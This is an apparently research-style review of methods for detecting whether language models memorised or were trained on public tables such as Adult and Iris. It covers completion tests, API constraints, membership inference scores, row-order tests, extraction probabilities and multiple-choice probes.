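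The high rates of copying without a prompt are less relevant to tables than they look, because the long copied passages were mostly licences, program code and standard notices. But the rates still show that a model can reproduce a lot of text without being asked to.

Something similar happened with the document openings. Between 9% and 14% of the answers contained a long copied passage, but at most 2.2% contained the true continuation, so most of the copied text came from other documents. A tester who compares the answer only with the expected row will miss this kind of recall, such as the real but misplaced survey weights GPT-4 gave on Adult.

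Repeated attempts found more copied text. When the prompts were document openings, 21% to 36% of them led to a long copied passage in at least one of ten answers. The gain would probably be smaller for an exact row, because only 1.8% to 3.1% of documents had their true continuation in at least one of the ten.

### What the service lets through

An API gives access to a product, which may not return what the underlying network would have written. Some settings that the original tests relied on are no longer available on every model.

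Temperature is the most important of these. The original tests used temperature 0, but Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that earlier model's temperature must be 1 or unset. Researchers found in a study of riddles, described below, that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also runs only at its default temperature. However, Nnona could run Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperature 0.

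At temperature 1, a model can fail to reproduce a row that it has memorised. Suppose a row has 30 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 97%. At temperature 0 it writes the row correctly every time, but at temperature 1 the probability of a correct row falls to 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Repeating the request makes it more likely that at least one attempt is correct, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely.

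Even at temperature 0, a model's output can vary between runs. Servers process many requests together, and small differences in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. If a digit early in a row changes, the model may continue with a different row.

A second restriction is on how the answer begins. Some APIs let the user write the start of the model's answer, which Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference calls "prefill". A tester could use prefill to start a row and have the model finish it, much as a base model would, but Claude Fable 5.2 rejects such requests with an error. The few-shot prompts of Bordt and colleagues don't need prefill because they end with a complete user message.

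Many recent models also produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can make a correct guess more likely, if the model works out a pattern in the rows, or less likely, if it composes a plausible row where it would otherwise have continued the file. On Claude Fable 5.2 the user can't switch the reasoning off, and Anthropic's API returns it in encrypted form, so the tester sees only the final answer.

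A model may also decline to answer. Developers train chat models to avoid certain kinds of output, which can include long verbatim quotation. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn that later training could make a model reproduce text more or less readily. In tests that Gemini 1.0 had passed, Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information, which may be an example of declining to answer.

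Separate programs may also check the output. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* page, classifiers can stop an answer midway if they detect a possible breach of policy, and the response is then labelled "refusal". Other filters block output that closely matches known texts. The model may have been reciting the table correctly when it was stopped, so a refusal or cut-off answer is a missing result, and counting it as a wrong row understates what the model has memorised.

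Tools cause the opposite error, a false positive, when a model uses them to obtain an exact copy of the table. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe tools that let its models search the web, fetch pages and run code. Even without web access, a model that can run Python may be able to print Iris or Wine, because the widely used library scikit-learn includes both.

Finally, the model may change between tests. A provider can update a model, or the filters around it, without changing the name that users request. Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and ordinary requests to it then returned an error, though researchers could apply for continued access. If the user has opted in, Anthropic's API can also pass a declined request to a different model, and the answer is then evidence about that model.

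### Thirty riddles and nine models

A test that used short texts instead of tables shows how much these factors can add up to. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet, gave nine models the first 40% of the words in each, and asked for the rest word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot in which 20% was often too little to identify the riddle and 60% left mostly a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

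They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the original in the same order, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as near-verbatim.

| Model | Near-verbatim | Exact | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 13% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 20% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 10% | 0.44 |
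| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 3% | 0.48 |

Nobody outside the companies knows which riddles were in each model's training data. But the riddles are popular texts from the open web, so it is unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 had seen 13 of them and Qwen3.5 only one. All nine models completed a well-known riddle about an echo. Six completed one about a map, and the other three had probably seen it too.

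Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many riddles, and its mean score was higher than GPT-5.4's. It had evidently learned something about these riddles, but a test that counts only near-verbatim answers would have found almost no evidence of this. This may be partly because riddles circulate in many wordings, just as tables circulate in several versions.

GPT-5.4 at first refused 4 of the 30 items but later answered all of them. If Fascendini and colleagues had counted the refusals as failures, the model's near-verbatim rate could have fallen from 30% to as little as 17%, with no change in what it had memorised.

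### Reading a failed test

A failed test shows that the model did not reproduce the requested rows on that date, with that prompt and those settings. If the test covered enough rows, it also gives an upper limit on how often the model would reproduce other rows from the same file under the same conditions. This limit applies only to recall, and the model may still have been trained on every row.

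Cooper and colleagues say that a text failing their test is "not evidence against memorization", because the test controls the rate of false positives but not of false negatives. The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats successful extraction as evidence of memorisation, but says that failure doesn't necessarily mean there was none.

Strictly speaking, a failure is some evidence against exposure whenever the test has any power at all. If false positives are very rare, Bayes' rule gives

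odds of exposure after a failure = odds before × (1 − power).

If a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a table was in the training data, and the test has a power of 2%, as in the experiments with OLMo 3 and Comma, a failure to reproduce the table lowers that chance only to 79.7%. With a power of 90%, the same failure would lower the chance to 29%. The tester therefore needs to know the test's power to interpret a failure.

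If a model recites the first rows of a table but can't complete later ones in the same format and through the same service, the format and a general refusal to recite are unlikely to explain the failure. The later rows may have been absent from the training data, the model may not have stored them, or it may need the beginning of the file to retrieve them.

To measure a test's power, researchers have to run it on tables that were in the training data and count how many it detects. They can do this if the training data are public or if they planted the texts themselves, as in *Hubble*. Bordt and colleagues write that they would ideally have inserted tables into the training data at random, but only OpenAI could have done that with its models. A tester also can't safely assume that a test's power on an open model applies to another model, because for passages with at least ten copies, the same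 test had a power of 48.5% on Comma and 2.8% on OLMo 3.

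## Which tests need more than the text an API returns?

A completion test at temperature 0 counts a row as a failure even if the model gets only one digit wrong. Testers who can read the model's probabilities can measure how close it came, and testers who have the training data can search it for the table. The tests below are ordered by how much access they need, from least to most.

| Access | What the tester can do |
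|---|---|
| The text of the answers | Have the model complete rows, quiz it about the table, or compare rows it generates with the file |
| Log-probabilities for the tokens of the answer | Also see how much probability the right token had when the model wrote another one |
| Probabilities for any text the tester supplies | Score how familiar a row looks, compare the published row order with shuffled ones, compute the chance of a verbatim answer |
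| The weights | Also read the full distribution over next tokens, alter the network, or train it further |
| The training data | Search for the table |

### What the leading APIs offer

At the end of 2026, someone testing a model through an API can reach the second level at best. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each token in the answer, with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. It says support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, but doesn't list which models support this one.

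Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's SDK. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty.

Google documents log-probabilities for Gemini, but its newer models may not support them. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to print the log-probabilities of generated tokens on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Google Cloud lists response fields for the top candidates at each step. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A second forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, says that Google's newer interface omits the log-probability settings.

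Even a few log-probabilities would improve the first token test. From text alone, the tester learns only whether the model's top choice was right, but log-probabilities for 20 alternative tokens can also show, for example, that the model gave the right age in an Adult row a probability of 20% when it wrote a different one. If the rows are in random order, a model with no memory of the file should on average give the true next age no more probability than an age from another row.

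But these log-probabilities cover only the tokens the model generates. Most of the tests below need log-probabilities for text the tester chooses, so researchers usually run these tests on models they can download.

### Searching the training data

If developers have published a model's training data, searching it shows directly whether the model was exposed to the dataset. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is possible for the Pythia and OLMo models but not for Llama or Qwen, whose developers have released the weights but not the training data.

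The tester has to decide what counts as a match. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the overlap between a text and a set of training documents D as the share of the text's n-word sequences that occur somewhere in D. For a text of m words,

overlap = (number of positions i where x_i … x_{i+n−1} occurs in D) / (m − n + 1).

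Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Texts that the Pile's creators had set aside for testing still shared many seven-word sequences with the training part. The overlap averaged 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for GitHub files. A partial match is therefore poor evidence that a particular document was in the training data.

Thousands of rows in the Adult dataset end in `40, United-States, <=50K`, so finding that string in a training corpus is weak evidence that the corpus contains the table. It is better to search for a row's rarest values together, such as a survey weight and the person's age, and to allow for copies with different separators or column names. The number of copies found is a rough guide to whether the model could recite the table.

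A search that finds nothing is conclusive only if it covered every stage of training. Gorla and Puduppully, for example, could search only the tables from Tabula-8B's additional training. A table missing from those may still have been in Llama-3-8B's original training data, which are not public.

### Scoring how familiar a text looks

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training raises the probabilities that a model gives to its training texts, so an unusually high probability may be a sign of exposure. The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text x of length N:

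L(x) = −(1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. For example, any competent model will give a low loss to a row of zeros. Duan and colleagues tested the loss alongside four other scores, most of which try to correct for this. For every score, a lower value counts as evidence of exposure.

| Test | Score | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Models predict their training texts better |
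| Reference model | L(x) − L_ref(x) | Subtract the loss under another model, which shows how hard the text is in general |
| Zlib | L(x) / zlib(x) | Divide by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive texts are easy to predict |
| Neighbourhood | L(x) − average loss of slightly altered copies | A memorised text should fit better than its near neighbours |
| Min-K% Prob | Average of −log p over the K% least likely tokens | Look only at the tokens that the model predicted worst |

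Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few tokens that the model gives very low probabilities, and that a training text is less likely to. They set K to 20 after trying several values.

Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In the first, eight tokens have a probability of 0.9 and two have a probability of 0.01. In the second, all ten have a probability of 0.37. The simplest score, the loss, is about 1.0 for both, so it can't separate them. With K = 20, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens. The first text then scores 4.6 and the second 1.0, which makes the second look more like training data.

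Min-K%, which scores a text by its least likely tokens, seems well suited to tables because most of a row consists of commas and common values that any model can predict. The few digits that reveal memorisation have little effect on an average over the whole row. But *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen texts made of common words for training data. A row of the Adult dataset with typical values in every column would probably cause the same error.

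A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's log-probability to account for the other tokens possible at that position. It needs the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

### Why the early results were too good

To show how well such a score works, researchers usually report its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

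Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%, compared with 0.67 for the loss. Their test collection, WikiMIA, contains 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and 394 on events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have seen. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to training. For instance, an article about an event in 2023 is likely to mention the year.

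Wang and colleagues report that Debeshee Das and co-authors trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without using any language model. It recognised 94.7% of the older articles while misclassifying only 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best membership test on the same collection. Good scores on WikiMIA are therefore not evidence that a method detects exposure.

A table has the same problem if the comparison rows come from a different file. If loss is lower on Adult than on ACS Income, the model may have been trained on Adult, or Adult's column names and category labels may just be easier to predict.

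Duan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking both groups of texts from the Pile. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the five scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56 on a mixture of all sources. No score exceeded 0.6 on any single source except GitHub. They attribute the poor results mainly to two factors: the models were trained on a vast amount of text roughly once, so individual documents left little trace, and the texts outside the training data shared many phrases with those inside it.

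They also changed a small fraction of the tokens in some training texts. The tests then confidently classified these texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. A tester whose copy of a table has slightly different values or formatting could get a false negative in the same way.

Wang and colleagues used Pythia to remove the remaining differences between the groups. Pythia's developers had shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy from step 97,000 of 143,000 and compared texts used before that step with texts used after it. Because of the shuffling, the two groups differ only in whether the model had seen them. Classifiers that used the text alone had AUCs of about 0.5, as expected. The six membership tests, including Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to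 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance.

The probabilities a model assigns to a text carry some information about whether it was trained on that text, but extracting it takes a great deal of computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a web corpus, so that any given text was in the training data of some models but not others. They could then check whether a new model's loss on the text was more typical of the models trained on it or of the rest. With 128 reference models and a single pass through the data, AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across model sizes.

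Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The experiments showed no correlation between how easily membership inference detected a text and how easily the text could be extracted, so a negative result from one kind of test shouldn't be taken to predict the result of the other.

Newer scoring methods have brought little improvement. *Gap-K%* (2026) still evaluates its method partly on WikiMIA, so those results have the problems of comparing texts by date. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% and Min-K%++ of 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on their length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

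A more promising approach for tables is to combine many weak results. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only if the tester examines many documents together. A table's thousands of rows probably entered the training data together or not at all. Suppose a score has an AUC of just 0.52 for single rows and is roughly normally distributed. With 500 rows from the table and 500 control rows, the difference in average score would be about 1.1 standard errors, which is unconvincing. With 10,000 of each, it would be about 5. But with a large sample, other differences between the two groups can also produce a significant result, so the controls have to be very closely matched.

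### Tables in fine-tuning data

Membership tests do much better on tables that a model saw during fine-tuning, a short final round of training. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on five collections of tables. Three (WTQ, WikiSQL and TabFact) consist of Wikipedia tables, and the other two are Adult and California Housing, cut into blocks of 20 rows. They trained the models on half of each collection and kept the other half as unseen data.

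The ranges below give the lowest and highest AUC for Min-K%++ among the four models, with the tables written as comma-separated lines. An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data.

| Collection | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 0.58–0.70 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.90–0.98 |
| TabFact | 0.62–0.69 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.80–0.90 |
| WikiSQL | 0.62–0.68 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83–0.89 |
| California Housing | 0.54–0.59 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.74–0.88 |
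| Adult | 0.54–0.55 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.64–0.72 |

German and colleagues summarise the three-epoch results as approaching 90% in most cases, which is fair for the Wikipedia tables but not for Adult. A test with a high AUC can still miss many tables the model has seen. On WikiSQL, the test had an AUC of 0.88 for Mistral 7B after three epochs, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen tables, it caught only 43% of the seen ones.

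The study encoded each table in six ways: JSON, HTML, Markdown, comma-separated lines, "Name: Alice | Age: 30" and "Name is Alice. Age is 30." The encoding made a large difference to the AUC, which for Mistral 7B on California Housing was 0.93 with column names and values separated by colons, but 0.55 with JSON. German and colleagues suggest that the tags and punctuation in formats like JSON and HTML divert training from the cell values.

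They also tested with a different table format from the one used in training. On TabFact, one model's AUCs were 0.82 to 0.87 when the formats matched and 0.62 to 0.82 when they did not. Some of the signal remained, which is encouraging for testers who don't know how a table was written in the training data.

These figures don't carry over to pre-training. The models had just seen the tables several times in quick succession, in a small dataset that contained little else. In pre-training, a table is a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and the model may have seen it long before training ended. The one-epoch figures are a better guide to a table that appeared once, though they are probably still too high. But a famous table like Iris has many copies on the web, which act somewhat like extra epochs.

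German and colleagues also tested the original models, before any fine-tuning. They assumed that the models had seen the WTQ tables during pre-training and had GPT-4o mini generate artificial tables for comparison. The AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.72, which they interpret as a sign that the models had probably memorised the real tables. But tables written by a language model can differ from real ones in many ways, as the old and new articles in WikiMIA do. The result is weak evidence of exposure without a check that the real and artificial tables can't be told apart from the text alone.

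### Testing whether the model prefers the published row order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of finding comparable texts by comparing different orders of the same rows. The test assumes that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have been published in any order. A model that never saw the file should therefore give the published order no higher probability, on average, than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file may have learned which row follows which, and should then give the published order a higher probability.

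The tester computes the log-probability ℓ₀ of the whole file in its published order and the log-probabilities ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m of m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with ℓ_j > ℓ₀) / (m + 1).

This works like the conformal test of Cooper and colleagues, with m shuffled copies of the file as controls. For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1).

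Four consecutive rows of Adult can be arranged in 24 ways. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of the other 23, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. This alone is weak evidence, but the training file has more than 8,000 blocks of four rows.

The second version of the test makes use of this. The tester splits the file into r blocks of neighbouring rows, known as shards, and shuffles the rows only within each shard. For shard i,

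s_i = ℓ(published order) − average ℓ(shuffled orders).

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is greater than zero. The following made-up values show the calculation for five shards.

| Shard | Published order | Average of shuffled orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −96.4 | −98.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −101.2 | −102.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −94.7 | −97.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −99.9 | −101.4 | 1.5 |
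| 5 | −97.3 | −99.9 | 2.6 |

The mean difference is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so t = 2.0 / (0.87/√5) ≈ 5.1. With five shards, this gives a p-value of about 0.35%. The model only needs to give the published order a somewhat higher probability in most shards to produce this result, even if it gets no values right.

The test suits tables because they have many short rows and usually circulate in one published order. How easy the values are to guess doesn't matter, since a column of zeros contributes about equally to the likelihoods of the published and shuffled orders. The Adult dataset is an especially good candidate because its row order is known to be random.

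To measure the power of the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 examples each. The test missed the three sets that appeared only once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. All seven sets that appeared 10 or more times had p-values below one in ten billion. In another experiment, with one to seven copies, the test detected some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. It needed fewer copies than verbatim recall, which took 16 to show a difference in *Hubble*, although the models and texts were different.

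If a dataset's rows are sorted, the test can report exposure where there was none. Shuffling the Wine file mixes its blocks of grape varieties, which makes the rows harder to predict even for a model that has never seen the file. The passenger numbers in Titanic would cause the same error. A tester could remove the numbers, or shuffle the Wine rows only within each variety, but either fix works only if the remaining order is arbitrary.

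Shuffled copies cause the opposite error. If the training data contained a table only in versions that people had shuffled before splitting them into training and test sets, the model may have learned every row, but it should not assign a higher probability to the row order in the tester's file.

Exchangeability is hard to confirm, so Oren and colleagues also ran the test on models that could not have seen the data. For MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, they excluded 14 of the 57 files because the test gave positive results even for those models. They then tested four public models on eight well-known benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which they consider borderline given the number of tests.

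By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the test to several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination in all except the base version of Gemma. Some of these findings may be false positives. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, any model should assign that order a higher probability, even one that has never seen the file.

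Oren and colleagues call their test "black box" because it uses neither the model's weights nor its training data. But it needs the probability the model assigns to a supplied text, so the log-probabilities that OpenAI and Google document for generated text are not enough.

### Computing the chance of a verbatim answer

Probabilities can also make the completion tests themselves more sensitive. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no result of a single attempt with the probability that the model writes the correct continuation. For a continuation z of k tokens after a given prompt, this is

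p_z = Π_{i=1}^{k} p(z_i | prompt, z_1, …, z_{i−1}).

The tester doesn't have to sample any answers. It is enough to run the model once on the prompt with the correct continuation attached and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The number of attempts n needed to see the continuation at least once with probability p is then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

To check the calculation, the researchers sampled 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

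In one of their examples, the usual test missed a passage that the model could reproduce. Pythia 12B received the first 50 tokens of a training text and had to supply the next 50. At temperature 0, it got the first 36 right, then chose a wrong token, and the rest went wrong too. The correct token was its second choice, and if it had chosen that one, all the others would have been right. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

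Tables should produce many cases like this, because one wrong digit makes the whole row wrong. Suppose a Diabetes row has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 98% each. For the remaining token, a digit of the pedigree score, it gives 50% to a wrong digit and 40% to the right one. At temperature 0 the model always gets the row wrong, but the probability of the exact row is 0.4 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 27%, and a model that had not seen the row could not guess it that often.

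With text output alone, a tester can only estimate p_z by repeating the request. If 20 attempts all fail, p_z could still be as high as 14%. Log-probabilities for the answer help a little more. In the Pythia example, they would have shown that the correct token ranked second, but not that the model would have completed the passage if given that token.

The method also has a version that accepts near matches, which could help when files write the same number differently, such as 3 and 3.0. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text from left to right. In every version, the tester must still compare p_z with its value for control rows.

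### Evidence from generated rows alone

A tester who has no access to the model can still look for traces of the data in rows that it has generated. Ward, Gu and colleagues, in *When Tables Leak*, study companies or hospitals that use a language model to produce artificial rows and then publish these in place of the real ones. Their test, LevAtt, writes each row as a string and finds the generated row closest to it. For a row x and a set S of generated rows,

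score(x) = −min_{s ∈ S} d(x, s),

where d is the Levenshtein distance. A high score means that some generated row is nearly identical to x. The idea is that long strings of digits rarely match by accident, so a close match suggests that the model copied them.

For each of 35 tables in the first set of experiments, the researchers put 32, 64 or 128 real rows in a model's prompt and had the model generate the same number of new ones. They then tested whether LevAtt could distinguish the rows in the prompt from other rows of the same table. The second column of figures covers only the 20 runs with the highest AUC for each model.

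| Model | Mean AUC, 315 runs | Mean AUC, top 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The average results are modest, but a few tables leaked almost completely. In some runs with TabPFN-v2, LevAtt identified every row from the prompt, while tests that compare rows as numbers did no better than chance.

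In the second set, the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on five tables. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 for RealTabFormer, which leaked most, and mostly below 0.6 for the other generators. Leakage from RealTabFormer grew with the number of rows it generated, because each additional row is another chance to reproduce a memorised one. It also grew with the number of digits per row, up to about 100 digits.

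LevAtt needs less access than any other test here, but Ward and colleagues used it only on rows from the prompt or from fine-tuning. In Nnona's experiment, the closest one on pre-training data, Gemini 3.6 Flash copied rows of the Adult dataset almost only from the top of the file, so LevAtt would probably have found nothing for a row from the middle. Controls are also harder to find for pre-training data, because the rows of an old public table usually went online all at once, whereas Ward and colleagues could compare rows that the model had received with rows that it had not.

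People who publish new tables can prepare for this kind of test. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues mix specially made examples into a test set before releasing it. A model that trains on the set learns to respond to these examples in an unusual way, which a tester can detect from its text output. Because the publisher chose the planted answers at random, a tester can calculate the false-positive rate. If each planted answer is one of ten equally likely options, a model that never saw the file will match three independent ones about once in a thousand tries. It is too late to do this for Iris or Adult because unmarked copies are already widely available.

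## Can questions to the model reveal exposure without verbatim recall?

If an API returns only text, a tester can't run most tests based on probabilities, but can still set easier tasks than reciting a row. A model that can't write a value from memory may still pick it out of a list, label rows whose class the tester has hidden, or generate rows with the same statistics as the real table. However, a model may also get these tasks right by reasoning, so success alone doesn't show that it has seen the table.

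### Multiple-choice questions about a table

The most detailed study of this kind appeared in October 2025 as *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*. Silvestri and colleagues later revised it as *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, with more tables, models and controls. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

They ask two kinds of question. In a completion question, the model sees a row with about a fifth of its values missing and chooses among five sets of values. One example from Adult describes a married man from India with a professional degree, who works 67 hours a week and earns over $50,000. The model has to choose his occupation, capital loss and age from these options:

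| Option | Occupation | Capital loss | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerical | 1669 | 82 |
| 2 | Farming or fishing | 2282 | 84 |
| 3 | Professional | 2415 | 39 |
| 4 | Farming or fishing | 1421 | 37 |
| 5 | Farming or fishing | 1411 | 62 |

An existence question gives the model five complete rows. One is from the table, and the other four are copies of that row with about a fifth of the values changed. The model has to pick the original. This is close to the membership test of Ronval and colleagues, but with five options instead of yes or no.

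If a table has p columns apart from the one that researchers usually predict, the number of missing or changed values is

m = max(1, min(p, ⌊0.2p + 0.5⌋)),

which gives three values for Adult and one for Iris. The column to be predicted always stays as it is. The method favours rows with unusual combinations of values, because a model is less likely to guess these from general patterns.

The prompt names the table, tells the model to reason step by step, and asks for a number from 1 to 5 between two markers, so a program can read the answer. Silvestri and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the method uses only text, so it would work through any API.

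### Four versions of each table

Silvestri and colleagues asked the same questions about altered versions of the table to find out what a correct answer depends on. Each version has 400 questions, 200 of each kind.

| Version | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | Everything |
| Like | Each cell is a new random draw from its column | How common each value is |
| Swapped | Categories trade places, and large numbers become small ones | Column names and the pattern of values across rows |
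| Obfuscated | Column names become f1, f2 and so on, and categories become codes | The numbers and the pattern of values across rows |

The swapped version replaces a number x with max + min − x, where max and min are the largest and smallest values in the column. Sepal lengths in Iris run from 4.3 to 7.9 centimetres, so a length of 5.1 becomes 7.1. Categories can be swapped in any way that leaves none unchanged. If there are only two, such as male and female, each becomes the other.

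The questions use the same row positions and hide the same columns in all four versions. The prompt names the table in every version except the obfuscated one, where it mentions only "a tabular dataset".

### Comparing the model with a random guesser

With five options, random guessing gives 20% correct answers on average. Silvestri and colleagues count a table as contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than random guessing on the real version. They use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions.

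On the real Titanic table, the model Mistral-7B got 64 of 200 completion questions right (32%). Suppose a random guesser got 40 right, including 13 that the model also got right. Then only the model was right on 51 questions, only the guesser was right on 27, and neither was right on 109.

| | Guesser right | Guesser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 13 | 51 |
| Model wrong | 27 | 109 |

The test ignores the questions on which both were right or both were wrong. If b is the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the guesser got right, the test statistic is

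(b − c)² / (b + c) = (51 − 27)² / (51 + 27) ≈ 7.4.

If the two were equally good, a value this large would occur about 0.7% of the time. This is below the study's 1% limit, so the result counts as contamination.

The result depends partly on the guesser's luck. If the guesser had got 48 right, including 15 that the model also got right, McNemar's statistic would be about 3.1, and the model's 64 correct answers would not be statistically significant. Since the guesser's true success rate is known to be 20%, a binomial test would be simpler, and it needs no actual guesses. On that test, Mistral-7B is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. McNemar's test is more useful for comparison with a guesser whose chance of being right varies from question to question.

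Silvestri and colleagues have two such opponents. Both are simple programs that know how common each value is in the real table but nothing about how the columns relate. They give each option o the score

S(o) = Σ log p(v | c),

where the sum runs over the values v that differ between the options, and p(v | c) is roughly the share of rows that have the value v in column c. One program always picks the option with the highest score. The other picks at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(S(o)). The verdict on contamination doesn't depend on either program.

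### What the questions detected

The study covers eight public tables and a synthetic one. The public tables are Adult, Titanic, Iris, Diabetes, Credit (credit card customers who did or did not default), and three that describe blood donors, mushrooms, and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. The ranges below show the six models' lowest and highest scores on the completion questions.

| Table | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated | Models counted as contaminated |
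|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 44–72% | 32–57% | 15–23% | 12–25% | 6 |
| Titanic | 32–57% | 32–54% | 12–33% | 20–30% | 6 |
| Credit | 20–81% | 21–41% | 17–32% | 36–68% | 5 |
| Iris | 15–53% | 19–33% | 8–17% | 17–24% | 4 |
| Diabetes | 17–23% | 15–23% | 14–20% | 19–42% | 0 |
| Blood donors | 17–27% | 20–23% | 17–28% | 23–31% | 0 |
| Mushrooms | 15–25% | 12–21% | 9–14% | 12–20% | 0 |
| Gamma rays | 13–21% | 17–20% | 14–23% | 14–23% | 0 |
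| Synthetic | 10–18% | 18–24% | 9–17% | 9–14% | 0 |

The models did worse on the existence questions. On Titanic, only the larger ones scored significantly above chance, and Llama-70B scored highest, at 42%. Larger models also tended to do better on the completion questions, which Silvestri and colleagues take as a sign that they can make better use of what they learned from earlier exposure. But larger models are also better at reasoning, so one would expect the same trend even if none of them had seen the tables.

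The first version of the study drew a different conclusion from similar numbers. Qwen-32B answered 73% of the completion questions on Adult correctly in that version, compared with 71% in the revision. But all the models failed the existence questions, and the paper concluded that they "do not remember data, but they remember meaning". It called this "semantic contamination", a category that includes having read descriptions of a table. Such dataset knowledge can inflate a score, but it doesn't show that the rows were in the training data.

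### Right answers without exposure

The Adult question above is easy to answer without knowing the table. A man with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week is much more likely to be a 39-year-old professional than an 84-year-old farmer. The study's example of an existence question has a similar weakness. All five rows describe an 81-year-old woman from Hungary with a bachelor's degree, but her education code is 8, 13, 8, 15 or 16. In Adult, "Bachelors" always goes with 13, so only one row can be genuine. A model could know this code from the first two rows of the file, which both contain it.

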